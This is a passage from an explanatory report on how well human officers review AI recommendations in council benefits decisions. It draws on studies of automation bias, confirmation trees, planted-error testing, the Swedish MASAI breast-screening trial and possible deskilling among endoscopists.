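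The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. That preference disappeared when they used the fair system, and they favoured men when they used the discriminatory one.

Participants often went against the systems' advice. Even when a system graded one applicant two points higher overall than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take automated advice, rather than automation bias. But a weak influence can still cause discrimination if it pushes everyone in the same direction, and participants also overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences. In later interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of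 Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance, along with monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose council officers review all 12,000 recommendations and the system is wrong on 4 per cent of them. The officers catch 60 per cent of the errors and overturn 2 per cent of the correct recommendations. The table compares this with a better system, which is wrong on 1 per cent.

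| | System wrong on 4% | System wrong on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results before review | 480 | 120 |
| Errors that officers miss | 192 | 48 |
| Correct results that officers overturn | 230 | 238 |
| Wrong results after review | 422 | 286 |

With the weaker system, review removes about 58 errors. At five minutes a file, the review takes 1,000 hours, or about 17 hours for each error removed. With the better system, the same officers correct 72 errors but create 238, which more than doubles the number of wrong decisions.

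The general condition is easy to derive. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that officers catch and *f* the share of correct results that they wrongly overturn. Review removes *ec* errors per file and adds *f*(1 − *e*), so it helps when:

*ec > f(1 − e)*

*e > f ÷ (c + f)*

For these officers, review reduces errors only if the system is wrong in more than about 3.2 per cent of cases (0.02 ÷ 0.62). This is the same as requiring more than half of their overrides to be right.

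An organisation can lower the threshold by getting officers to catch more errors or overturn fewer correct results. If the council's officers overturned only 0.5 per cent of correct results, the threshold would fall to about 0.8 per cent, and reviewing the better system's results would leave about 107 errors instead of 120. The council might reduce wrongful overturns by requiring officers to name the document that justifies each change, though this could also discourage some good corrections.

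If officers review only refusals, and a wrongful refusal again counts as five times as bad as a wrongful payment, each correction offsets five wrongful overturns. The threshold then falls to 0.02 ÷ (5 × 0.6 + 0.02), or about 0.7 per cent. If 1 per cent of refusals were wrong, reviewing them could therefore be worthwhile even though it would increase the total number of mistakes.

### Why people miss errors

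The calculation treats the officers' catch rate as fixed, but it may fall as the system improves. If four officers share the council's files and the system is wrong on 1 per cent, each officer sees a wrong recommendation about once every eight working days. An officer who has agreed with the system a hundred times in a row has good reason to expect it to be right again.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) says his own research found that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. He argues that public bodies encourage this when they set speed targets, because questioning the system takes an official longer than agreeing with it.

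People also defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. An officer is therefore likely to rely on the system most when she assesses hardship, where its recommendation is hardest to check. People defer to human advice too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert.

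People may check AI output less even if they are not biased. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, March 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI system and check the result, or hand it over unchecked. She weighs the chance of a right result against the effort each option takes. If the system's error rate halves, a minute of checking is worth half as much to her because there are half as many errors to find, so she rationally spends less time checking.

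A better AI system can lead to worse work. In an example based on the model's illustrative values, the worker gets 75 per cent of tasks right and the AI gets 65 per cent right. A right result is worth 14 units more to her than a wrong one, so if she hands tasks to the AI and doesn't check the results, she loses an average of 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 units per task. If doing a task herself takes effort equivalent to 1.3 units, that is less than the loss, so she does it herself. When the AI improves to 70 per cent, the average loss falls to 0.7 units, which is less than the effort she saves. If she is poor at checking, she then hands every task to the AI, and her share of right results falls from 75 to 70 per cent.

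The organisation may lose much more from a wrong result than she does, so a choice that is sensible for her can be bad for the organisation.

The model also predicts that a tiny difference in checking skill can switch a worker from doing every task herself to handing them all over, because each task she hands over brings her the same expected gain or loss. With the original values and an effort of 1 unit per task, a worker whose checking skill is 0.35 on the model's scale does every task herself. A worker whose skill is 0.36 hands over every task, catches about 35 per cent of the AI's errors and gets about 74 per cent of the tasks right, slightly less than if she had done them herself. A manager who saw two similar employees behave so differently could wrongly conclude that one of them was careless.

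When Huang and colleagues assume that partial delegation has its own advantages, the switch becomes more gradual, but the main results remain. They illustrate how to fit the model with data on one clinician reading chest X-rays. The clinician got 17 of 38 cases fully right alone and 15 with AI, but took about a third less time with AI. The two-case difference is too small to prove anything, and they present the exercise as a demonstration rather than a test.

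### Keeping two judgements apart

If people judge AI advice poorly, an organisation can have them decide cases without seeing it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, the *hybrid confirmation tree*, in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI system each decide a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also without seeing the AI's answer.

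Berger and colleagues recombined more than 41,000 recorded human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. They compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with an average gain of 4.45 points.

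The gain comes from the way each method handles disagreement:

| When the person and the AI disagree | AI advice | Confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | The person adopts its answer in 34% of cases | The second person agrees with it in 71% |
| The AI is wrong | The person rejects its answer in 80% of cases | The second person rejects it in 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. This helped when the AI was wrong, and the tree was then 11.89 points less accurate than AI advice. But the AI was right 77 per cent of the time, so the tree was more accurate overall. The tree would be a poor choice for a system that is often wrong, or for cases where the system's rare mistakes are especially harmful.

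A person and an AI can make the same mistake, and because their answers match, the decision tree accepts them without further review. To make this less likely, the council's officer should work from the original documents, not the system's summary.

The tree can do worse than AI alone. If officers are right on 90 per cent of files and everyone's errors are independent, a system that is wrong on 4 per cent of files would leave 480 errors a year on its own, and the tree would cut that to about 206. With a system that is wrong on 1 per cent, the tree would raise the number from 120 to about 142. Real errors overlap, so the tree would probably do worse than these figures.

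The other difficulty is time, since a person has to decide every case from scratch. The second person broke the tie in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. Using the tree for all 12,000 applications would take more time than the council spent before it had AI. The council could instead use it for the 5,000 harder applications that officers decide anyway. At 45 minutes each, the tie-breaks would add 825 to 1,838 hours to the existing 3,750. The total would still be below the 6,000 hours officers would need to read every application without AI.

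The council could reserve its most experienced officers for tie-breaks, as Berger and colleagues suggest, because experts are scarce and most cases never reach the second person. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the least accurate third of people scored 8 points higher with the tree than with AI advice, while the most accurate third scored 1.9 points higher.

### Judging first, and what to show afterwards

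A cheaper version uses one officer, who records her own answer before seeing the system's. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose this for accountants, who would then check the AI's claims against their sources and write down why they accepted or rejected them. They have not tested whether it improves judgement. They warn that an early mistake can bias the accountant's later judgement and that compulsory checks can become a formality.

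The confirmation tree results lend some support to their first warning, because people who had reached their own view adopted correct advice that contradicted it only about a third of the time. Judging first may therefore protect an officer from the system's mistakes but make her less likely to use its advice to correct her own. The council could address this by sending cases where she and the system disagree to a colleague, which would make the method a confirmation tree.

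Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad. In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues compared their tree with 16 versions of AI advice that included explanations or related information. The tree was more accurate in 11 of the comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. All 16 came from a task where unaided people did little better than chance. Expert dermatologists did no better with explanations than with advice alone.

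An explanation can also persuade people for the wrong reasons. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the coherence of an explanation helped predict whether the AI was right, but people relied more on surface features such as quotations. Spatola cites an analysis finding that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided. A link to the line in the bank statement that shows Ms Reed's £600 would meet that condition better than three paragraphs on why her savings count.

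*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways to make people think harder about an AI system's plan for a piece of writing. People missed the fewest errors when they saw the plan's assumptions and the most when they got "what if" questions. A council could have its system display "assumes that the £600 is available to spend" beside a recommendation to refuse. The officer would then see the disputed point, provided that the system can identify its own assumption.

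A second opinion on the AI's advice may help some reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

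Having other AI models check an answer is one of the few remedies with a randomised trial behind it, but those models may spot planted errors more easily than the natural mistakes that AI models tend to share. If they approve a wrong answer, that could do harm. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams that had started with the right answer were misled more than 10 per cent of the time when two AI systems agreed on wrong advice.

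### Planted errors and limits on workload

The council can estimate how many errors its officers catch by planting files with deliberately wrong recommendations among the real ones. If each of four officers received one a week, the council would have about 200 results a year. An officer who caught 30 of 50 would have a true catch rate of roughly 46 to 72 per cent. That range is too wide for comparing her with a colleague but may be enough to notice a serious problem.

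The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a council that planted only glaring mistakes would overestimate how well its officers catch errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 29 per cent of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41 per cent at three points and 55 per cent at four.

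It should also score their final decisions instead of asking whether they agree with the system. Experts in the same study could often tell planted errors from correct AI ratings, but they changed their own ratings at similar rates after seeing either. They changed 21 per cent after a planted error and 17 per cent after a correct rating.

Planted errors measure only how often officers catch mistakes. To estimate how often officers overturn correct results, the council needs a second officer to decide a sample of changed files independently. It must also make sure that no planted file leads to a letter or a payment. Officers should know that the tests exist, since secret tests could damage trust. The occasional planted error might also help keep officers alert, though the experiment on teaching videos did not test that.

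A workload limit addresses a different cause, lack of time. If only two officers, with 1,500 working hours each, are available for the 5,000 harder applications, they have 36 minutes per file instead of 45. Without a limit, they will work faster or check less, and the monthly figures will not show the difference. A limit that preserves 45 minutes for each file would leave 1,000 applications in a queue, where the manager and the councillors can see them.

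The case for limits rests more on argument than on trials. In Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's model, a fixed time budget can make careful checking impossible, and workers move towards delegating without checking. Rewarding visible checking leads more workers to check in the model. But an officer can open a bank statement without reading it, so the council would do better to reward officers for catching errors than for opening documents.

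### Dividing the work

The most convincing success comes from breast screening in Sweden, where AI helped determine how many radiologists read each examination. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the system scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the system's findings.

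Sánchez summarises earlier results from the trial, in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and reduced reading workload by 44 per cent. But finding more cancers at screening does not prove that the method misses fewer dangerous ones. The final analysis therefore counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due, or within two years of the last round.

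*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI support was not worse by more than 20 per cent. Screening found 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer.

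The trial took place in one country with one AI system, and it did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm. It also did not test the AI alone, so it can't show whether radiologists and AI together do better than AI alone. It does show that a good division of labour can both improve results and save time. A radiologist still read every examination, and the time saved came from using the second reader selectively.

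*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result and the AI acted as a third reader. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the judgements independent but saves no reading time.

Other evidence supports this. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. They treat this as something to test in further experiments, because they checked many such patterns and the experiments differed in several ways at once. For benefits work, *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the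 chatbots were accurate.

The council could have one officer decide each hardship case from the original documents and use the system to select which cases get a second officer. Hardship cases have no later diagnosis to reveal mistakes, so the council would also need to have a second officer read a random sample of the remaining cases.

### Losing the skill to check

Every remedy that relies on officers assumes that they can still assess hardship themselves. The most discussed evidence that AI can erode such skills comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland, where doctors had begun using AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per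 cent.

The study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors, but it was not a randomised trial. Margondai and colleagues report that critics found differences between the patients in the two periods that could affect detection. The study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel. Neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. The result is consistent with a loss of skill but does not prove that one occurred.

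Earlier technologies have had mixed effects on people's skills. Margondai and colleagues cite research finding that pilots who flew with automation kept their manual flying skills fairly well but became worse at diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. Reviews of classroom studies found that calculators improved students' problem-solving. Generative AI may have different effects because it can take over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, but there is no long-term evidence on this yet.

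The pilots are the more worrying comparison for the council because it wants its officers to diagnose failures. It could have them decide one in twenty of the harder files, or 250 a year, without AI help. The officers would lose only the time the AI advice would have saved on those files. If a second officer reviewed the decisions, the council could also see whether unaided accuracy was falling, although with 250 files a year a drop from 90 to 84 per cent would be only just large enough to distinguish from chance.
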